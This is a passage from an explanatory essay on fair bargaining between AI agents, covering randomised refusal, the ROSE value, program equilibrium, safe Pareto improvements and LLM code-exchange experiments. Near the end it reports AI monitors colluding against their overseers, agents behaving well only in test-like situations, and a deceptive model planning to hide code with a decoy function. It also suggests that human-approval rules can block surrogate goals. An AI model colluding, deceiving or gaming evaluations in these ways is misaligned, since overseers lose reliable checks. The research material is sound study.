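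| Offer | All responders accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects | Limit under the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 | n/a |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 | 56% |

People refuse very low offers far more often than they would need to if everyone followed the rule. The high scorers are too lenient with $4 offers, so a proposer who knew that would earn more by being slightly unfair.

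### Sets of fair outcomes

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure for any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not feel exploited. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in every player's fair set, then picks one that it cannot improve for one player without hurting another.

This works only if all the fair sets have an outcome in common, so the players cannot choose them freely. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that keeps it from being exploited, and small changes in the others' behaviour must not force it to jump to an entirely different response. Under these conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a common outcome.

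In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation gives both players 1 and mutual defection gives both 0. Each player believes it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore refuses to let the other have more than 0.8, and lowers that limit by a tenth of its own shortfall from 1.1. Both players end up with about 0.77. Armstrong's version would give them 0.8 each, so the penalty lowers each payoff by only about 0.03, while the disagreement itself lowers it by 0.2.

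In another example, one player minds only if the other gets more than it does, while the second always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it has cooperated. The procedure then allows everything from full cooperation to complete exploitation of the second player, with no rule for choosing among these outcomes. The post notes that players may consider it fair to exploit others. Like the reciprocal language models that took advantage of unconditional cooperators, an agent using this procedure needs some other reason to be kind to a counterpart that never resists.

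### Whose fair price?

Yudkowsky deliberately took the fair outcome as given and asked only how to defend it. Tough negotiators can use the same defence. A buyer who declares $68 to be fair can accept $80 with a probability just under 0.4, so that a seller expects to gain less than $8 by asking for $80, compared with $8 by selling at $68. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), an online debate, discusses whether refusing an unfair offer is therefore just another threat. Several participants concluded that the difference depends on what counts as fair, and that the payoffs alone may not settle this. For example, two people dividing apples could argue endlessly about who is hungrier.

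The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, proposed in 2022, is meant to identify a fair point without rewarding threats. Under the older CoCo value, a player who acquires a new way to hurt the other becomes entitled to a larger share. To find the ROSE value for two players, imagine that a coin toss decides who goes first. The first player takes as much as possible while leaving the other just willing to go along, and the fair point is the average of the two possible results. In the bicycle sale, the price would be $100 if the seller went first and $60 if the buyer did, so the fair price is $80. If the seller could also scratch the buyer's car whatever he agreed to, the fair price would still be $80.

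The protection is incomplete because a player can still gain by threatening to hurt the other side unless it gives in, though less than under the CoCo value. Some bargaining problems with several issues also have more than one ROSE point, so the two sides must still bargain over which one to use.

The result can also depend on how one describes the sale. If the buyer and seller have to agree on a price, the formula gives $80. But if the seller can only keep the bicycle or hand it over, and the buyer can only choose how much to pay her, the formula has him pay just enough to make her willing, about a cent more than $60. A buyer and seller who disagree about the fair price could easily disagree about the description too.

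### What the seller knows and believes

Refusing a $92 offer four times in ten costs the buyer an average of $3.20 per offer. A participant in the 2026 debate pointed out that the buyer gains nothing from this if the proposer doesn't know about the rule in advance and won't meet the buyer again.

Random refusal works with fewer sellers recognising it than flat refusal does, though. Suppose that sellers who recognise a buyer's rule ask for $80 and all others ask for $92. A lone random refuser earns more than the accepters around it if more than 21 percent of sellers recognise its rule, while a lone flat refuser needs more than 40 percent to do so. Random refusal is therefore easier to start in a market full of accepters, although it deters fewer of the sellers who cannot recognise it.

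The simplest way to inform the other side is to state the probabilities in advance, as a risk analyst named Kennedy describes doing before a performance review in *Probabilistic Negotiation*. Kennedy promised to stay at the company with certainty after the highest rating, with 90 percent probability after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent if the company imposed an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and Kennedy stayed.

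Commenters doubted that this would work elsewhere. One warned that it could permanently damage trust in a workplace less used to thinking in probabilities. Another argued that announcing a fixed minimum deters a rational counterpart just as well, while announcing odds may tempt an optimistic one to gamble on a low offer. A counterpart might also reply that it has already fixed its offer and cannot change it.

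That last problem is still in dispute. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems. It describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before seeing what the other has done. A reader suggested random acceptance, because no sensible agent would commit to an unfair demand against a counterpart known to use it. The reply was that the agent may have committed earlier, when it expected the counterpart to use some other rule. For example, a seller who set her agent's price at $92 because most buyers accept it will not lower it for one buyer whose agent accepts at random.

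The rule's defenders say the buyer's agent should ignore the timing of the seller's commitment, since otherwise every seller would try to commit first. Ignoring the timing protects future buyers more than the present one, who still expects $4.80 instead of $8.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies strategies that limit the damage when commitments clash. Under certain conditions, neither side does worse than if it had conceded completely. That is valuable when failure means war, but not in the bicycle sale, where conceding completely is no better than an impasse because both gain nothing.

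### Judging how much the seller gains

The buyer's agent needs to know the seller's minimum to calculate 20/*g*, and a small error can make the rule fail. Suppose the agent assumes a minimum of $60, always accepts $80 and accepts $92 with probability 0.6. If the true minimum is $70, the seller gains $10 by asking for $80 but expects 0.6 × $22, or $13.20, by asking for $92. Asking for $92 is more profitable for any seller whose minimum is above $62, so the rule fails if the agent's estimate is more than $2 too low. Accepting $92 only half the time raises that limit to $68, so an agent that is less sure of its estimate should refuse more often.

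The same uncertainty makes failed deals more likely. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) analyses bargaining in which one player claims a share of some resources and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as the signal gets noisier. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both players see the signal, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. A buyer's agent with a private estimate of the seller's costs is in a similar position, because it sees her price but not the share of the surplus she is claiming. Wolitzky's result suggests that the agent would do better to base its refusals on something both sides can see, such as recent sale prices.

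### Other customers

Yudkowsky also warned that refusals may not deter a counterpart who has alternatives. If an agent responds to an unfair price by buying half as many paperclips, a seller who can sell the other half elsewhere on the same terms loses nothing. The agent's calculation therefore has to include what the seller can do after a refusal.

Suppose the seller can find another buyer at $80, but the search costs her *c* dollars in time and trouble. If the first buyer accepts $92 with probability *p*, she expects 32*p* + (20 − *c*)(1 − *p*). This is less than the $20 she could have had from him immediately if

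*p* < *c*/(12 + *c*)

When there is no other buyer, *c* is 20 and the limit is 0.625, as before. If the search costs $10, the limit falls to about 0.45, and if it costs $5, to 0.29. When another fair buyer is already waiting, a refusal costs her nothing, so *c* is zero and any chance of acceptance makes $92 worth trying.

An alternative can also change which price is fair. If a dealer has offered the seller $75, she will not accept less, so the surplus with this buyer is only $25 and an equal split puts the price at $87.50. A price of $92 gives her a gain of $17 instead of $12.50, so the buyer can accept it with any probability below about 0.74 and still leave her worse off on average than at the fair price. A buyer that does not know about the dealer will refuse too often.

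### Walking away and staying away

Even without other customers, a seller can try again with the same buyer. If the agent accepts $80 after refusing $92, opening high earns the seller an average of 0.6 × $32 + 0.4 × $20, or $27.20. The rule therefore works only if the agent ends the talks when it refuses $92, even though the buyer would gladly pay $80.

An agent can reduce the damage by haggling first and refusing at random only what appears to be the seller's final offer. But a seller may have a good reason to return with a better price, such as having tried elsewhere and discovered that her bicycle is worth less than she thought. An agent that never reopens talks will lose some of these sales, but to reopen them it must decide whether the seller has learned something or is testing it.

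The buyer also has to let an unlucky roll stand, as he would a flat refusal. The seller may suspect that the agent never rolled. Kennedy offered to fix the random number beforehand with a hash, a kind of digital seal that would let the company check the result later, but the company did not think it necessary.

A language model may not keep to the odds by itself. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested refused unfair ultimatum offers more often when steered towards sadness or disgust. If the mood of a conversation has a similar effect, the true acceptance rate could drift from the announced one. It would be safer to have ordinary code draw the random number and let the model handle only the conversation.

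## Programs that read each other before they bargain

A rule for refusing $92 deters only sellers who know about it, and a seller may dismiss an announcement as a bluff. If the buyer's agent is a program, the buyer can show the seller its source code instead. If the seller does the same, each program can read the other before it names a price. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) worked out what such programs could achieve. It started from an idea of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

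### Conditional cooperation in a single meeting

In a program game, the players of an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, submit programs instead of choosing moves themselves. Each program receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

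Suppose each player can either cooperate by giving the other player $3 or defect by keeping $1. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Without programs, each player gains $1 by defecting, whatever the other does. With programs that read each other, a player who submits code that defects may cause the other program to defect too, and so lose $3 to keep $1. Tit-for-tat creates the same incentive by retaliating in the next round, but these programs need no next round, so they could work between strangers who meet once.

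The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and several others, including Tennenholtz, later rediscovered it. Two copies earn $3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most $1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. Nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with an exact copy, which also cooperates.

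The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in the AI safety podcast episode *49*, that an extra space in the code is enough to break an exact match between two programs. Two players can agree in advance on what to submit, but companies that write bargaining software separately will almost never produce identical files. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

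### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never prove anything false, FairBot cannot cooperate with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

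Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, using a result from logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is not obvious, because each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem applies to any statement S. If a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. This condition is not met automatically, because a formal system cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true.

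Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof. Both therefore cooperate, and S is true.
3. These two steps use nothing except the programs' code, so the formal system can carry them out. It can prove that if S has a proof, then S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

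The argument does not work for mutual defection. FairBot defects only when its search fails, and the formal system cannot prove that the search will fail.

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a working FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if both search far enough, even if one searches further than the other. They can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages. The searches could be very long, though. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, allow up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, for a full proof that a trivial program always defects, although they think a hardworking student could write one out by hand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based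 Program Equilibria* that if the counterpart is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

### Cooperating after a simulation

An agent could avoid proofs by running the other program and copying its move. But if both programs do this, they run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability, ε, of cooperating immediately, without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move.

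Suppose ε is 5 percent and two of these programs meet. Each program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating without simulating its counterpart, so the chain ends after an average of 19 simulations. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, back to the first. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat because it "starts" by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, except that the earlier rounds all take place inside the simulation.

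This program is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5 percent of the time, so it earns $0.95 on average instead of $1. The defector earns $1.15, still far less than the $3 it would have earned by cooperating. A defector earns 1 + 3ε dollars on average, so defecting does not pay as long as ε is below 2/3. A smaller ε reduces the program's loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. With ε at 1 percent, the program loses an average of one cent to a defector and needs an average of 99 simulations to deal with a copy of itself.

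The method is harder to use with more than two sides. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, even though they work in different ways. One principal can therefore use FairBot and the other the simulating program, and each still gets the $3. The copy-matching program cooperates with neither.

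### How to treat a program that always cooperates

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since FairBot could have taken $4 instead of $3, so they designed PrudentBot to take the $4. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table lists the program's own earnings first and uses an ε of 5 percent for the simulating program.

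| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | $4, $0 | $1, $1 | $3, $3 | $1, $1 |
| FairBot | $3, $3 | $1, $1 | $3, $3 | $3, $3 |
| PrudentBot | $4, $0 | $1, $1 | $3, $3 | $3, $3 |
| Simulating | $3, $3 | $0.95, $1.15 | $3, $3 | $3, $3 |

PrudentBot needs the second test because the first cannot distinguish a counterpart that retaliates from one that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues proved that any program of this type that bases its choice only on how its counterpart acts toward it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. To find out whether a counterpart ever retaliates, the program has to check how the counterpart acts toward another program.

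Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against a program that always cooperates by comparing that program to a cold virus. One could say the virus cooperates with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. They argue that the urge to be kind to a program that always cooperates comes from treating the program as a person. They allow an exception for anyone who cares about the virus as much as about their friends, since that changes the payoffs.

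A fair-minded principal falls under this exception, because the agent that always cooperates belongs to somebody. For a person with β = 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, getting $4 while the other side gets nothing is worth 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, and $3 each is worth 3, so FairBot serves that person better. PrudentBot resembles the vengeful players and the reciprocal language models described earlier, which were firm with greedy counterparts and took advantage of those that never resisted.

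PrudentBot still has the advantage of protecting a market from defectors. In a market full of FairBots, programs that always cooperate can spread, just as buyers who accept any price can, until using a program that always defects becomes profitable. PrudentBots prevent this by leaving unconditional cooperators with nothing, even though those cooperators are harmless themselves.

### From cooperation to a price

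Both sides in the prisoner's dilemma know what cooperation is, but in a bicycle sale they also have to agree on a price, and reading each other's code does not settle it. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot face a bargaining problem in games with several good outcomes, and that the theory does not resolve it.

Copying the other program's move punishes a defection in the dilemma, but it doesn't punish a high price in the bicycle sale. A buyer's program that simulates the seller's and copies its price agrees to pay $92, and with ε at 5 percent, it would do so 19 times in 20. To be conditionally fair, the program has to refuse to buy at $92, so its author must already have decided that $80 is fair.

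Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a general result about which outcomes programs can support. Each player has a threat point, which is the most it can get if everyone else tries to hold its payoff down. Any outcome the players can reach that gives each of them at least its threat point is the result of some program equilibrium. The proof extends the copy-matching program. If everyone has submitted the same code, each program plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player has submitted different code, the other programs hold that player to its threat point.

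The theorem allows very unequal outcomes. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first earns $1.80 on average and the second $3.40. The arrangement is stable because the first player would get $1 by submitting any other program. In repeated games, according to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), players who care enough about the future can also sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

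Suppose each program names a price for the bicycle, and the sale goes through only if the two prices match. Either side can block the sale, so both threat points are zero. Every price from $60 to $100 then meets the theorem's conditions.

| Price both programs support | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Seller gains after changing her program | Buyer gains after changing his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 | $8 | $32 | $0 | $0 |
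| $80 | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| $92 | $32 | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| $99 | $39 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

An impasse qualifies too, because it gives each side zero, which is no less than its threat point. Readable code therefore makes both fair and hard deals possible, since it lets a fair-minded buyer credibly refuse $92 and a tough seller credibly refuse $80.

Accommodating programs do not settle the price either. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies players who submit rules of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Some pairs of rules contradict each other, as when one person will go on holiday only if the other goes, and the other only if the first stays at home. Other pairs fit several outcomes. If the buyer's and seller's programs each accept whatever price the other names, every price fits. Bastianello and Ismail count this as a disagreement unless one outcome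 is better for everyone, and no price is better for both the buyer and the seller. They note that the two sides could agree beforehand to settle such cases by tossing a coin.

All of this assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other. Showing the code may also reveal that value. A seller who reads "accept anything up to $100" in a buyer's program knows exactly how much she can ask for. Oesterheld similarly says that trading firms hide their programs because they gain at one another's expense.

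### Two programs that miss each other

Suppose the seller submits a program that always names $92, and the buyer submits one that always names $80. There is no sale, even though each program has the other's full source code.

This can happen even when both principals choose sensibly. DiGiovanni and colleagues explain it with two assistants that schedule a meeting, and the same reasoning applies to the bicycle. The seller may believe that most buyers' programs ask for $80 but give in to a program that can propose only $92. Agreeing to $80 would gain her $20 for certain. Insisting on $92 would gain her $32 if the buyer's program gives in and nothing if it does not, so she should insist if she thinks the chance of its giving in is above 62.5 percent. The buyer may hold the corresponding belief about sellers. Agreeing to $92 would gain him $8, and insisting on $80 would gain him $20 if her program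 gives in and nothing if it does not, so he should insist if he thinks that chance is above 40 percent. If she thinks 70 percent of buyers give in and he thinks half of sellers do, both will insist and neither will gain anything.

In a program equilibrium, each player's program is the best reply to the program the other player actually submitted. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume only that it is the best reply to what the player expects the other to submit. This is more realistic for two strangers, and it explains how programs that can read each other can still fail to agree.

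### Safe Pareto improvements

An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players negotiate that leaves no player worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and makes at least one better off in some cases. The change does not require the players to agree on what is fair.

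DiGiovanni and colleagues build these improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default, which is an ordinary bargaining program, and a fallback rule. It first checks whether the counterpart's program can also renegotiate. If so, it computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If they would waste a possible gain, and both fallback rules select the same better outcome, the program acts to bring about that outcome. In every other case, it follows its default.

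In the scheduling example, one principal prefers the first time slot and the other prefers the second. A meeting is worth 3 to a principal in their preferred slot and 1 in either of the other two slots, and no meeting is worth 0. If both defaults are stubborn, no meeting takes place. With a fallback, the principals meet in the third slot without either accepting the other's demand.

The two sides could also argue about which fallback to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain without the other losing. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1 for each, as in the third slot. Self-interested players are then guaranteed at least this much without first agreeing on a particular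 improvement.

This guarantee is worth nothing in bargaining over the bicycle's price, but it has some value in the dispute over where to hand the bicycle over. The seller's lowest payoff in that dispute is $20, from meeting halfway, and the buyer's is $10, from collecting the bicycle at her home. Suppose they could also meet at a car park, where she would gain $20 and he would gain $10. Two programs that insist on different places would then send them to the car park, and the seller and buyer would each gain as much as by giving in completely.

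In that example, the fallback can also leave both sides worse off by changing what they demand. Without it, a seller who insisted on her home risked losing the sale. With the car park as a fallback, she can insist at no risk, because the worst she can get is the $20 she would have had by giving in. The same is true of the buyer and his $10. If both therefore always insist, they end up at the car park with $20 and $10, less than the $26.67 and $13.33 they averaged without the fallback, when each insisted a third of the time.

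DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan from April 2026, treats this as a central problem. One proposed condition is that an agent must demand the same as it would have if the counterpart had refused to take part. Taking part then cannot leave the counterpart in a worse bargaining position than refusing. To enforce the condition, a program has to determine from the other program's code what that program would have demanded after a refusal. The agenda also reports that one of the 2024 paper's algorithms is open to exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally.

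Some safe improvements are meant for conflicts that cause real damage. Two sides might bargain as before, but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Another method, a surrogate goal, gives an agent something new to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Suppose a seller might threaten to scratch the buyer's car. If the buyer's agent cares slightly more about a worthless toy car, the seller will threaten the toy. The agent concedes as much as it would have conceded to protect the real car, but if the talks fail and the seller carries out the threat, the buyer loses only a toy.

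### Small details with large effects

Critch and colleagues object that people cannot reliably predict what programs like these will do. One of their examples is a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it finds no proof either way. It also never exploits another program, since it defects only against programs that provably defect.

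Its behaviour depends on how far it searches. If it considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot prove even that a program which always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. If it considers proofs of up to a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Surprisingly, two of these programs defect against each other if both search far enough. Because each program acts on a proof of defection rather than cooperation, the same argument from Löb's theorem that made two FairBots cooperate makes these two defect.

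FairBot's mirror image is the program made by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code. How the two play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. That proof system treats the two words alike, so any proof remains valid and keeps its length after the swap. When the two programs search equally far for proofs, they must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates. FairBot gets $4, and the generous-looking mirror image gets nothing.

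A principal who chose between the two from a plain description might easily pick the wrong one. Duclaux and colleagues responded by writing the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They resolved several of Critch and colleagues' other questions in the same way and refuted one of that group's examples. A company could in principle check its negotiator against a list of known counterparts before releasing it, but the check would cover only programs that someone thought to include.

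Oesterheld's compatibility result is also a partial answer, because it requires PrudentBot to tolerate a simulating program that sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. With ε at 5 percent, the simulating program defects against that program 95 percent of the time. A PrudentBot that requires a defection rate of at least 95 percent will cooperate with the simulating program, but one that requires 99 percent will defect. The two sides then lose an equilibrium worth $3 to each because of a setting their principals probably never discussed with each other.

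### Races to commit first

Sometimes one side can read the other's program before writing its own. This is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma because, as Oesterheld points out, the first player can submit a program that runs the second player's program and copies its move, which gives the second player a reason to cooperate. In the bicycle sale, however, a seller who goes first can submit a program that always names $92, and a buyer who goes first can submit one that always names $68. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, perhaps before they know much about each other.

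The danger is greatest when a program has to commit some time before it can see the other side's commitment. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60 percent. In the bicycle sale, a seller who demands 60 percent of the $40 names a price of $84, and a buyer who demands the same share names $76. The prices are only $8 apart, but neither program can change its demand, so they lose all $40.

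Renegotiating programs would limit the damage in a conflict with more at stake, but only if both sides adopt them in time. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proofs assume that the players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the core argument does not need this assumption, but that this work still needs checking. A hasty commitment could also rule out renegotiation later. For example, if a developer forbids an AI system to change its goals without human approval, the system cannot adopt a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve it. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so adopting them early may be part of the remedy for a race to commit.

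The agenda was written in the hope that developers will keep these options open while doing so takes little effort. That is reasonable for systems that could start a war, but a person who sends an agent to buy a bicycle has less to gain from it.

### Collusion between readable agents

FairBot's guarantee protects its own principal from exploitation, but it doesn't protect third parties, who can be harmed when two agents cooperate. Suppose two sellers have two bicycles each, and two buyers each want one. If both sellers ask for $92, each sells one bicycle and gains $32. If both ask for $80, each gains $20. If only one asks for $80, she sells both her bicycles and gains $40, and the other gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers, and competition normally pushes both to $80. But if each uses a FairBot that can read the other's code, both keep the price at $92, and each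 buyer pays $12 more.

Tournaments create similar temptations. Filan took part in one where each entrant could submit three programs and bet on which program would win. He realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit programs that cooperated only with one chosen program, and to bet on that program.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion in AI safety, where developers often set one AI system to check or argue against another. If the two systems can cooperate against the people who rely on them, the check fails. To study this, they give each program only a set of probabilities about which opponent it faces. Their version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level of caution. If it assigns a 70 percent chance to facing another FairBot and a 30 percent chance to facing a program that always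 defects, it cooperates at a caution level of 60 percent and defects at 80 percent. Unlike the original FairBot, this version can be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be the defector.

In the experiments, more transparency let the programs sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when more successful programs spread through a population. The researchers conclude that designers of such checks should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

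The same advice is hard to apply in a market, because a fair-minded buyer needs the seller's agent to be able to read the code of the buyer's agent. A marketplace could show each agent's code only to the agent on the other side of a sale, and hide it from rival sellers. Buyers and sellers could still make conditional deals, and sellers would find it harder to keep prices high, though sellers who use the same well-known program could still guess what their rivals are running.

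If programs can hide too much, letting them read each other has no benefit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, programs can support only the outcomes that were already equilibria without them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect again. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because an agent can behave well in every situation that resembles a test and differently in a real sale. A buyer whose agent refuses $92 needs some proof that the code the seller reads is the code that will answer her.

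## Transparency in practice: language models that exchange code, and price rules that can be verified

A seller with proof that the buyer's code is genuine still has to understand it. FairBot's proofs may be infeasible for large programs, but a language model can read another agent's code much as a human programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models do this and then had them write programs that played against each other.

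### Reading a stranger's strategy

The reading test uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model receives the source code of one strategy and must predict whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To keep models from simply recognising famous strategies, the researchers also prepared masked and obfuscated copies. The masked copies have no comments and use meaningless class names. In the obfuscated copies, nearly every name is a random string.

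OpenAI's o4-mini got the highest scores: 87.6 percent on the original code, 88.0 percent on masked code and 84.2 percent on obfuscated code. Some smaller models did badly unless they reasoned before answering, which raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40 to 80 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance, which is a drawback for an agent that accepts $92 six times in ten.

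The test covers only half of what a seller needs to know. The correct answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates, because neither defects first, but only tit-for-tat retaliates. A seller thinking of asking for $92 needs to know whether the buyer's agent would refuse.

Suppose sellers could tell refusers from accepters 88 percent of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. When refusers make up half the market, sellers ask for $80 from agents that look like refusers and $92 from the rest. Refusers then earn $17.60 on average, and accepters earn $9.44. But when refusers are rare, most of the agents that look like refusers are accepters that sellers have misread. If refusers make up less than about 8 percent of the market, sellers earn more by asking everyone for $92, and refusers earn nothing.

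### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs of ten such cycles each. The programs also received each other's current code while they played, so a program could examine code that its author had not yet seen. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which Lerer and Peysakhovich had tested their reciprocal agent.

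The copies had one of three sets of instructions. GPT-4o then compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified the new program's purpose. One category was the countermeasure, which is code that neutralises part of the opponent's previous program.

| Agent | Instructions | What its programs tended to do | Stable population in the dilemma | Stable population in the Coin Game |
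|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising | Maximise its score and defend it | Mix exploitation with countermeasures | No | Yes |
| Cooperative | Maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and defend it if necessary | Use countermeasures and sometimes copy the opponent's logic | Yes | No |
| Deceptive | Maximise its score and mislead the opponent where that helps | Attempt exploitation and use feints | Yes | No |

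Of the three types, the cooperative agent is the closest to a conditionally fair one, and its cooperation hurt it in individual matches. All three types scored highest against cooperative agents, and the other two exploited them moderately. The deceptive agents did not outscore their opponents by much, even though they were allowed to mislead them.

Whether a principal would have earned more with another agent depends on the game. The last two columns of the table come from a simulated population that started with equal numbers of each type of agent. Types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over the whole population. In the dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. Once nearly everyone in the dilemma uses a cooperative agent, a principal who switches to another type earns less.

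Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the difference comes from how hard it is to write a good reciprocal program. Tit-for-tat takes a few lines, and the programs for the dilemma became simpler over time as the models settled on versions of it. Programs for the Coin Game have to plan routes around a grid, and they became more complicated. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent made cooperation worthwhile in the same game, but only after long training.

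The experiment is weaker evidence for readable code than for reciprocity. It had no comparison group whose code stayed hidden. The programs also examined each other's code most in the first cycle and much less after that, when they relied mainly on past moves. The buyer and seller of a bicycle, who meet once, would have no past moves to rely on.

In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code, without seeing the opponent's program first. Over 20 rounds of the dilemma, these programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round, so they were less fragile than programs that cooperate only with exact copies. But the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions. Those instructions also suggested counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, a kind of check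 that a defector beat in the early tournament Oesterheld recalled.

### Code written to mislead

In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent chose coins by a fixed rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the best one. It also planned to hide the simulation by adding a decoy function and describing the real one as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the description, so the simulation was visible in the code.

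Feints may be harder for an opponent to spot than the results imply. GPT-4o could read each agent's written plan as well as its code, while the opponent saw only the code. A buyer's agent that reads a seller's program would also see only the code.

### The same rule and different estimates

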